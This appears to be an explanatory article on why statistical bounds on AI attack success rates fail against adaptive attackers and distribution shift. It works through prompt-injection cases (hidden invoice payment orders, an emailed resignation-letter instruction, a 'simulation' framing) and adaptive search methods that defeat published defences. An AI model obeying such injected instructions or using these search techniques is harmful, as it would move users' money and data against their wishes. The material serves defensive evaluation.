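# Hidden assumptions in statistical guarantees under adaptive attackers and distribution shift

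## What a statistical guarantee promises and what it takes for granted

A statistical guarantee about an AI system is an upper limit on how often the system fails, which a tester calculates from a sample of trials. Developers use such limits when they cannot check a system on every input it might receive, which is always the case for systems built on a large language model (a program that takes in text of any kind and produces more text in response). The reasoning is much older than AI. Drug regulators use it to calculate an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, and a factory can use it to do the same for the share of faulty bolts in a shipment after testing a few hundred.

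The limit holds only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, in a sense that statisticians define exactly. Unlike bolts under inspection, people who attack AI systems react to defences. Even without attackers, a system's inputs in its second year may differ from those in its first. When the condition fails, the mathematics is still correct, but the limit no longer applies to the system in use.

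### An assistant that can send payments

Suppose an assistant built on a language model reads a company's incoming mail and can send payments. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which content that an AI system reads contains hidden instructions meant to make it act against its user's wishes. An invoice might contain an order to pay a different account, written in white text on a white background. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes this weakness to language models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can misuse for their own benefit.

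Real cases come close to this one. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an attack that OpenAI found against its own browser agent. An email in the user's inbox carried hidden instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Such an agent can also forward sensitive mail or transfer money. OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the agent becomes a higher-value target as it does more for its user. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so a buyer will want to know how often it works.

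Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 messages, each containing a prompt injection, and none leads to a payment. The attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, for a stated attacker, set of tasks and number of attempts) was 0 out of 300. The tester can make different claims about message 301 depending on where the 300 came from.

### The general form of the claim

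Guarantees of this kind mostly share one form:

> If the test examples are independent draws from a distribution $D$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the failure rate under $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

In symbols, let $f$ be the system, $S$ the sample of $n$ test examples, and $R_D(f)$ the probability that $f$ fails on a fresh draw from $D$. The tester calculates $\varepsilon$ from the sample and the chosen $\delta$, and the claim is that

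$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\big[\,R_D(f)\le \varepsilon(S,\delta)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

This guarantee is conditional. Mathematics can prove that the bound holds if the assumptions do, but it can't prove the assumptions, which are factual claims about how the tester obtained the messages.

The distribution $D$ assigns a probability to every possible input. In the example, $D$ covers messages that carry injections, so $\varepsilon$ limits the share of attacks that work. The share of all mail that causes a wrongful payment is a different number. If one message in a thousand is an attack and one attack in a hundred works, that share is one in 100,000.

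$D$ is also larger than the list of 300. "None of these 300 worked" describes only the list, but a buyer usually wants a claim about all of $D$. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. When NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, the uncertainty intervals were wider for generalized accuracy because they also reflect the chance involved in which questions were included in the test. Some pairs of models may differ clearly on the fixed questions but not across the population.

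"Failure" also needs a definition, which must settle whether the assistant fails if it prepares the fraudulent payment and then asks the user to approve it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate is never a property of the model alone. It also depends on the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and can spend), the sampling and the unit counted. Kaur's example of the last is the published documentation for Anthropic's model Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response cannot be calculated from what Anthropic published.

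The confidence level, $1 - \delta$, is how often the procedure would give a true bound if the sampling were repeated. For 300 clean trials and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 1 percent. This does not mean that the assistant's failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent, because that rate is one fixed number and only the calculated limit varies from sample to sample. If a thousand testers each drew their own 300 messages from the same $D$, tried them on the same assistant and calculated their own limit, on average at least 950 of them would get a true one. The rest would get a false limit and could not tell from their own data that it was false. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) gives the same reading for confidence regions generally.

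Calculating the probability that the assistant is safe requires an estimate of how likely that was before the test, which the test does not supply. Kaur's calculation compares two hypotheses about the failure rate, and a clean test multiplies the odds between them by a fixed factor. If the hypotheses are a rate of 1 percent and a rate of half a percent, 300 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 0.22. Someone who started at even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 18 percent. Someone who started at ten to one in favour of the higher rate should still give it 69 percent after the same test, at the same confidence level.

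### Independent draws and exchangeable ones

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. An ordinary test can violate either condition. If the last hundred messages come from a newer attack tool than the rest, the examples do not share a distribution. If the tester writes ten templates and makes thirty variants of each, the examples are not independent. When one variant fails to fool the assistant, the others from the same template probably fail too, so the 300 messages may carry little more information than ten. Kaur points out that benchmark builders commonly work from templates and paraphrases, so a benchmark's nominal size overstates how much evidence it provides.

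A weaker condition is sometimes enough. Examples are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. Shuffle a deck of 52 cards, half of them red, and deal two without putting the first one back. The probability that the first is red is 26/52. If it is red, only 25 of the remaining 51 cards are red, so the probability for the second card drops to 25/51, and the draws are not independent. But red followed by black has probability

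$$\frac{26}{52}\times\frac{26}{51},$$

and black followed by red has exactly the same. The order carries no information, and before anyone looks, each card has the same one-half chance of being red. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the members of an exchangeable sequence as "identically distributed, but not necessarily independent". Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, and the cards show that the converse is false.

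The mail tester can use this. The tester has an archive of 1,000 attack messages but time to try only 300, so the tester picks 300 at random, which makes them exchangeable with the remaining 700. Suppose each message has a danger score based on how close it comes to getting a payment through, and no two scores tie. A message picked at random from the 700 then has a probability of exactly 1/301 of being more dangerous than all 300 in the test, because each of the 301 is equally likely to rank first. This calculation requires no knowledge of the assistant or of how the messages work. But if an attacker looks for the most dangerous message and sends that one, the 301 messages are no longer equally likely to rank first, and the 1/301 figure doesn't apply.

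Exchangeability supports fewer conclusions than independence. It justifies predictions about the next message from the same archive, but not limits on the failure rate under $D$. Suppose the owner of the archive tossed a coin to choose between two attack kits, one that never works on this assistant and one that always does, and filled the whole archive from the chosen kit. To anyone who does not know how the coin fell, the messages are exchangeable, and each has a one-half chance of working. Half the time, the tester will see 300 harmless messages and calculate a limit of about 1 percent, when the failure rate under $D$ is 50 percent. The procedure's nominal confidence is 95 percent, but its limit is correct only 50 percent of the time.

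### The average input and every input

A system's failure set is the set of all inputs on which it fails. The failure rate under $D$ is the probability that $D$ assigns to this set. A statistical guarantee therefore bounds the set's probability under one particular distribution. It does not establish whether the set is empty or how hard it is to find an input in it.

An average-case claim about the assistant is that a message drawn from $D$ rarely gets a payment through. A worst-case claim is that no message within some stated range ever does, which is the kind of claim a formal proof is meant to establish. Suppose the assistant pays out on any message that contains one odd sequence of twelve words, and on nothing else. Messages drawn from $D$ almost never contain those words, so a test will come out clean whether it uses 300 messages or 300,000. The average-case claim is true, but an attacker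 who learns the twelve words succeeds every time.

Kaur makes the general point that the failure set can have a tiny probability under the test distribution and a probability close to one under the distribution in use. Nothing in the test rules this out, so a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester adds an assumption linking the two distributions. Much published research seems to leave that assumption unstated. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness to attack, lists eight assumptions that this literature relies on but never explicitly validates. It ranks the assumption that a fixed attack suite represents safety as the most consequential, followed by the assumption that average robustness approximates worst-case safety.

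Average-case claims are still useful when nobody is searching for inputs that cause failures. If the company is worried that the assistant misreads honest invoices, it should ask what share of them the assistant misreads. But that average doesn't answer a question about an adversary, who would search for invoices that the assistant misreads.

### How the sampling condition breaks

Testers mostly rely on three kinds of statistical guarantee:

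- A held-out attack success rate comes from running a finished system on examples that nobody used to build or tune it, and yields an upper limit on the rate under $D$.
- A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") limits the error of a rule that someone chose with the help of data, such as a mail filter that beat a hundred other candidates on past messages.
- Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage; a mail filter might return "attack", "harmless", or both when it cannot tell.

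The standard versions of held-out rates and PAC bounds assume i.i.d. examples, while conformal prediction needs only exchangeable ones. These methods assume little else. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal coverage holds for any model and at any sample size, though a model that fits the data badly produces large, uninformative prediction sets. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from violations of the sampling assumption.

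The assumption fails most obviously when someone chooses the inputs. OpenAI found the resignation-letter email with an automated attacker it had built to search for messages that work. An archive of attacks that people wrote before the assistant existed is not a sample of what such a search finds, and a criminal with a similar tool has no reason to draw from the archive.

The mail can also change without anyone intending harm. If the company opens an office abroad, or its suppliers switch to new invoicing software, its mail will no longer match the test data. Sometimes the test data differ from real use from the start. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is limited evidence of a gap, because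 the real queries represent ordinary use, and attacks should differ from ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic. This is a problem for the mail assistant, because real attack traffic is the $D$ that its buyer cares about.

Finally, the tester may already have used the data. Suppose twelve of the 300 messages worked at first, the developer adjusted the assistant, five worked on the next run, and after a few more rounds none did. The final zero partly reflects adjustment to these particular messages, and the assistant might do worse on a fresh 300. Whole fields have a milder form of this problem. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how researchers could in principle have drawn new training and test data for every evaluation, but instead drew each once and kept it as the standard. This let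 everyone compare results on image collections such as MNIST and ImageNet, but many teams also tuned their methods while watching scores on the same test examples.

A test set needs to be larger if it will be reused. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) derives how much larger for leaderboards that report only the best scores so far, when people submit $k$ systems and adapt each one to the feedback. If the benchmark scores systems on a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of $k$, as it would without adaptation. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\log k$, the test set has to grow like $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm and multiplies the square root by ten.

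The other remedy is to keep the test data away from developers altogether. NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy helps with reuse but with nothing else on this list. Even if 300 attack messages are kept secret, they are still a fixed set, and an attacker can send a message that isn't in it.

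## Bounding an attack success rate from a held-out test

The simplest of these guarantees comes from a held-out test, such as the one in which all 300 attack messages failed against the mail assistant. If we assume for now that the messages are independent draws from $D$, the limit of about 1 percent follows from two lines of algebra.

### No successes in 300 trials

Let $p$ be the attack success rate under $D$. One attack fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent attacks all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 2 percent, a tester would see 300 failures in a row in about one test out of 430. If $p$ were half a percent, this would happen in 22 percent of tests. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 2 percent and weak evidence against half a percent. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly $\delta$:

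$$(1-p_U)^n=\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

With $n=300$ and $\delta=0.05$, $p_U$ is 0.99 percent.

A clean test gives a false limit only if the true attack success rate is above $p_U$. If it is, the probability of a clean test is below $\delta$. So whatever the true rate is, the probability that the test comes out clean and the tester publishes a false limit is at most 5 percent.

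When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p_U$ is close to $-\ln(\delta)/n$. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is 2.996, the 95 percent limit after $n$ clean trials is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. At 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the limit for 300 clean trials rises from about 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials that a tester needs to support a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

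$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, limiting the attack success rate to 1 percent requires 299 trials without a successful attack, a limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995, and a limit of 0.01 percent requires 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the limit therefore requires about ten times as many trials. Even a limit of 0.1 percent is modest for an assistant that reads mail from strangers, because it allows ten successes in 10,000 attempts.

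### When some attacks succeed

Suppose three of the 300 messages lead to a payment. The observed rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could easily be higher. The Clopper-Pearson method, named after two statisticians, extends the same reasoning to any count. If $x$ attacks succeed, the upper limit is the rate at which a result of $x$ or fewer successes has a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

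For $x=0$ only the term $(1-p_U)^n$ remains, which gives the formula above. For other counts, a computer can solve for the limit numerically. With 300 trials at 95 percent confidence, one success gives a limit of 1.57 percent and three successes give 2.56 percent. Because successes come in whole numbers, the method is usually conservative, meaning that its limits hold somewhat more often than 95 percent of the time.

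Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. For 0 of 300, its upper end is 1.2 percent. A buyer concerned only about the rate being too high can use the one-sided limit of 0.99 percent, but two reports are comparable only if they use the same convention.

The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Establishing a limit of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes either 299 trials with no successful attack or 473 trials with at most one. Suppose a tester plans for 299, sees one attack succeed, and then adds 174 more trials in the hope of passing the 473-trial test. Each test is valid alone, but if the true rate is exactly 1 percent, a tester who gives the system both chances will pass it 7.6 percent of the time rather than 5 percent.

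### Thirty variants of ten templates

All of this assumes independent trials. How much information the tester loses when the 300 messages are 30 variants of each of ten templates depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of one template. If a template has $m$ variants, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, arises because each of the $m$ outcomes from a template contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the other $m-1$. With $m=30$ and $\rho=0.5$ the factor is 15.5, so 300 trials give about as much information as $300/15.5$, or about 19, independent ones. When no attack succeeds, the formula for that case then gives a limit of about 14 percent, rather than the 1 percent the tester claimed. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the limit to nearly 4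 percent.

This correction is approximate because the design effect describes only how much an average varies, and the probability of seeing no successes depends on more than that. If each template either works on this assistant or does not, and each variant of a working template succeeds with the same probability, the exact limit at a correlation of 0.5 is about 15 percent. If success rates instead vary smoothly across templates, following a Beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), the exact limit at the same correlation is about 7 percent. The tester also cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, because 300 failed attacks give no information about which attacks succeed together.

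A cruder approach avoids guessing the correlation by counting each template as one trial. The result is then 0 successes in 10, which gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the share of templates that would get a payment through in at least one of 30 variants. The success rate per message can't exceed that share. This limit only requires that the templates be independent draws, but it is high because there are only ten of them.

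### Counting trials in a published result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of the model as a browser agent in 129 environments that the company had kept out of training. Each environment contained prompt injections from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The red-teamers had ten attempts per environment, and a program checked whether each attack reached its goal. No attempt succeeded. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

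The zero applies to the model combined with a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls auto mode. One safeguard flags incoming text that looks like an injected instruction, and another blocks potentially dangerous actions. When Anthropic switched these safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments (9 percent) with the model's extended thinking on and in 15 (12 percent) with it off. A developer who builds a browser agent on the same model without comparable safeguards should use these rates instead of the zero.

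The test recorded no successes in ten attempts in each of 129 environments. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate would be 0.23 percent. But the ten attempts in each environment share a page and a task, so environments are the safer unit to count. The limit for 0 of 129 is 2.3 percent, and it applies to the share of environments in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The company's previous model, Opus 4.8, had one success in the same test with auto mode on, which gives a limit of 3.6 percent. The difference between one success and none is well within chance.

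The choice of unit matters even more in the card's test of computer use, where the model operates a screen directly. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.8 percent. Counting scenarios instead gives 1 of 14 and an upper limit of about 30 percent. The two limits bound different rates, but with either unit, the 14 hand-made scenarios are not a random sample of the tasks that users will give the model.

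### From one attempt to many

Attackers don't have to stop after one failure. If every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Putting the limit from a clean test into this formula gives $1-\delta^{k/n}$. After 300 clean trials, the 95 percent limit on an attacker's chance of success is 14 percent with 15 attempts, 63 percent with 100 and 95 percent with 300. A clean test therefore provides almost no assurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did.

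We can use published results to check whether attempts combine this way. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on an indirect prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK and US government testing institutes and several AI developers. Human attackers had written injections for 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The benchmark's builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. Opus 5 ran with extended thinking and without added safeguards. An attacker's chance of success was 0.2 percent in one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance within 15 would be about 3 percent.

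Rounding explains part of that gap, since a rate of 0.15 percent also rounds to 0.2 and would predict 2.2 percent. The gap is much larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63 percent at 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38 percent and 99 percent. The rates come from Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which also uses attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 charts the benchmark twice, once for injections hidden in outside content and once with direct attacks by the user included, so the rates above may also count direct attacks, which are not prompt injection in the sense used here.

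The table shows these results alongside others from the two cards. The rates for 200 attempts come from Shade tests run with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by independence | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed set of injections | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same set | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
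| GPT-5.6 Sol, same set | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

Assuming independence overpredicts the attack success rate in every row, likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. If 95 of 100 scenarios resist every attack and each attempt works 40 percent of the time in the other five, the average success rate per attempt is 2 percent, and the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed in 26 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts. The attacker will almost certainly succeed in the five weak scenarios by then, but more attempts cannot raise the rate above 5 percent. Opus 5's computer-use result has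 this pattern. In the one weak scenario 7.5 percent of attempts worked, and in the other 13 none did, so the average of 0.54 percent does not describe any of the 14.

Let $\theta$ be the success rate in a scenario drawn at random. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the chance of success within $k$ attempts, averaged over scenarios, is $1-\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^k]$. Because $(1-\theta)^k$ is a convex function of $\theta$, this average is at most $1-(1-\mathbb{E}[\theta])^k$, the value the simple formula gives. For $k>1$, the formula therefore overstates the average risk unless every scenario has the same success rate. An attacker who redesigns the attack after each failure does not make independent attempts and can exceed the prediction.

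The overstatement is an average over scenarios, so it should not reassure a company whose own use of the model resembles the weak scenario. A company that knows this about its use should plan for a success rate of 7.5 percent per attempt instead of 0.54 percent. At that rate, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 69 percent of the time.

These figures are a few months old, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

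### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A tester who wants the success rate at 1,000 attempts may not be able to run that many in every scenario. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER, a method that estimates how success rates vary and extrapolates from a smaller test. They study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The same mathematics applies to prompt injection if scenarios replace harmful requests.

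Each request $i$ has its own success rate $\theta_i$, and SABER's central assumption is that these rates follow a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are positive numbers, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the curve rises steeply towards zero, which suits a test in which many requests hardly ever succeed. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution gives the success rate within $N$ attempts:

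$$\text{ASR@}N \;=\; 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the approximation is good for large $N$. The share of requests for which all $N$ attempts fail shrinks like $N^{-\alpha}$. If all requests had the same success rate, this share would shrink exponentially, which is much faster.

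Under a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average success rate per attempt is 9 percent. If every request had that rate, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 99.9 percent of requests. Under the Beta distribution, 100 attempts succeed on 74 percent and 1,000 attempts on 89 percent. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the attack still fails on about 40 percent of the requests where it had failed before, because $10^{-0.4}$ is about 0.4.

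To apply the method, a tester makes $n$ attempts on each request and counts the successes. A computer then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ under which those counts are most probable. This is better than calculating a separate rate for each request and fitting a curve to the rates, because a request that survived ten attempts may still have a success rate of several percent. The version that worked best in most of the tests then starts from the measured rate at $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

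$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. The 1.66 figure comes from their abstract; their introduction gives 1.25. They also found that success at one attempt poorly predicts which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a simple attack that makes random surface changes to a prompt had a lower success rate than a rival method at first, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

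The extrapolation is valid only under three assumptions. Success rates must approximately follow a Beta distribution, including near zero. Attempts on the same request must be independent and have the same success rate, so the attacker gains nothing from seeing earlier failures. The attacker, the model, the judge scoring the responses and the mix of requests must all stay as they were in the test. Feng and colleagues state this last assumption, warning that the fitted values are properties of the chosen data and that a shift may change every extrapolation.

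The region near zero is the hardest to check, as the three published rates for Opus 4.5 illustrate. A Beta distribution that matches the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85 percent at 100, but the published rate was 63 percent. One that matches the rates at one and 100 attempts predicts 27 percent at ten, but the published rate was 33.6 percent. A much cruder model, in which each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of working in 63 percent of scenarios and no chance in the rest, fits better than either. It predicts 4.7, 34 and 63 percent at one, ten and 100 attempts.

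At 1,000 attempts, the crude model still gives 63 percent, while the Beta distribution that matches the rates at one and 100 gives about 83 percent. This isn't a fair test of SABER, because SABER would use the counts for each scenario and not three averages. But counts from 100 attempts would leave much of the same uncertainty. If one attempt in 1,000 works in a scenario, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the scenario will then look the same as one in which nothing works. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker would probably succeed in it. To extrapolate, a tester has to assume how many of the unbroken scenarios are of this kind.

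### A competition with 464 attackers

All these calculations start from a list of attacks, and people usually produce such lists by trying to break particular models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 for coding and 8 for computer use. The published rates cover 37 of these scenarios and exclude the four in the first wave.

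In each scenario the participant wrote the text for one fixed slot in something the agent would read, such as the body of an email. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then had a single turn to respond, during which it could use several tools. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

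After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, an overall success rate of 3.2 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look worse when counted by scenario, since at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8 percent succeeded.

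The attempts were far from independent. The organisers' duplicate check caught only identical text, and one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For the tool-use scenarios, the published 95 percent interval runs from 4.68 to 4.96 percent, about the width that 90,000 independent attempts would give. Because a few prolific participants reused their best ideas, the real uncertainty must be larger.

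Dziemian and colleagues interpret their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom see the whole conversation or know the names of the agent's tools. This seems right about attackers' access but not about their skill. Participants' experience varied, and a few skilled ones disproportionately influenced the results. An average that includes beginners' failures does not give an upper bound on the best participant's success rate. They also caution against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment, partly because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack.

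### Which attacks the sample represents

There are at least four published success rates for a single attack attempt against Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that Shade succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in coding scenarios. The competition's participants succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition and ran them again, and 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5. On the earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the rate was 4.7 percent. Some of this spread comes from differences in tasks, settings and definitions of success. But the 0.5 and 2.5 percent rates come from largely the same scenarios and differ mainly in which attacks were included.

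The source of an attack makes an even larger difference. In the same rerun, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 in the competition worked on it again at least half the time. A tester could therefore measure a success rate of zero or of at least 50 percent for the same model, depending on which model the attacks had worked on before.

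The organisers have published 95 of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model in the rerun. A tester who runs this list against one of those closed models will probably see 0 successes out of 95. The formula for zero successes then correctly gives an upper limit of 3.1 percent, but that limit applies to attacks written for a different model and selected because they don't work on this one. To calculate a limit that matters to a buyer, the tester must first establish which population of attacks the list is a random sample of, because the formula doesn't specify it.

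## Testing with an attacker who responds to the defence

Developers usually test a defence on a static test set, a list of attacks chosen before examining that defence. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. Even a correct statistical limit calculated from a static test set does not cover this attacker.

### One member of the failure set is enough

Suppose the mail assistant's failure set has a probability of 0.1 percent under $D$. An attacker who draws messages at random from $D$ needs 1,000 tries on average to find one that works, and has an even chance of finding one within 693. If the assistant always reacts to the same message in the same way, the attacker can then keep sending that message to every company that uses the assistant, and it will succeed every time. The failure rate under $D$ is still 0.1 percent, and a test on fresh draws from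 $D$ would confirm it.

Language models respond partly at random, so let $s(x)$ be the probability that message $x$ works. A held-out test bounds the average of $s(x)$ over $D$. The attacker wants a single $x$ for which $s(x)$ is high, and

$$\max_x s(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(x)].$$

The inequality does not limit how large the maximum can be. Even if the average is one in a million, the maximum can be close to 1.

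Feedback can make the search much shorter. In the earlier example of the odd twelve-word sequence, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{48}$ sequences, too many for a blind search to find the right one. But if the assistant's mail filter reveals a suspicion score that changes slightly whenever one more word is right, the attacker can find the words one at a time, in at most 120,000 tries and about 60,000 on average. Real systems seldom give such clear feedback, but an attacker can still use a detector's confidence score, the wording of a refusal or the agent's visible actions to judge which of two failed attempts came closer.

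### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this kind of search to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers had typically tested these defences with static test sets or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence, and had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

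Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes attacks, observes how the defended system responds, and uses the result to propose better ones. A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal values to estimate which changes to the text would help. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that gets better at writing attacks through training. A search attacker keeps the most promising candidates and has a language model rewrite them. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacker they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

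The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking. The search attacker raised that rate to 96 percent. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1 percent to above 95 percent. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90 percent of them, and PIGuard, the most resistant, let through 71 percent.

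The results for a defence called MELON separate the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the content it read rather than from the user, so MELON flags it. The search attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowing how MELON works, and 95 percent of the time with a full description of it.

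Part of the rise from 2 to 96 percent may come from repetition. A search makes many attempts at each task, and independent attempts with a 2 percent chance of success each would also reach 96 percent after about 160 attempts. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their rates cannot be compared across defences, because they kept each defence's original test procedure. The original claims are still misleading, since a buyer who read "2 percent" would not have expected a persistent attacker to succeed on nearly every task.

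On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search attacker succeeded in 69 percent and the human participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. But a tester with only the automated attacker would have recorded failed attacks in the other 31 percent of scenarios, even though a working attack existed for each one.

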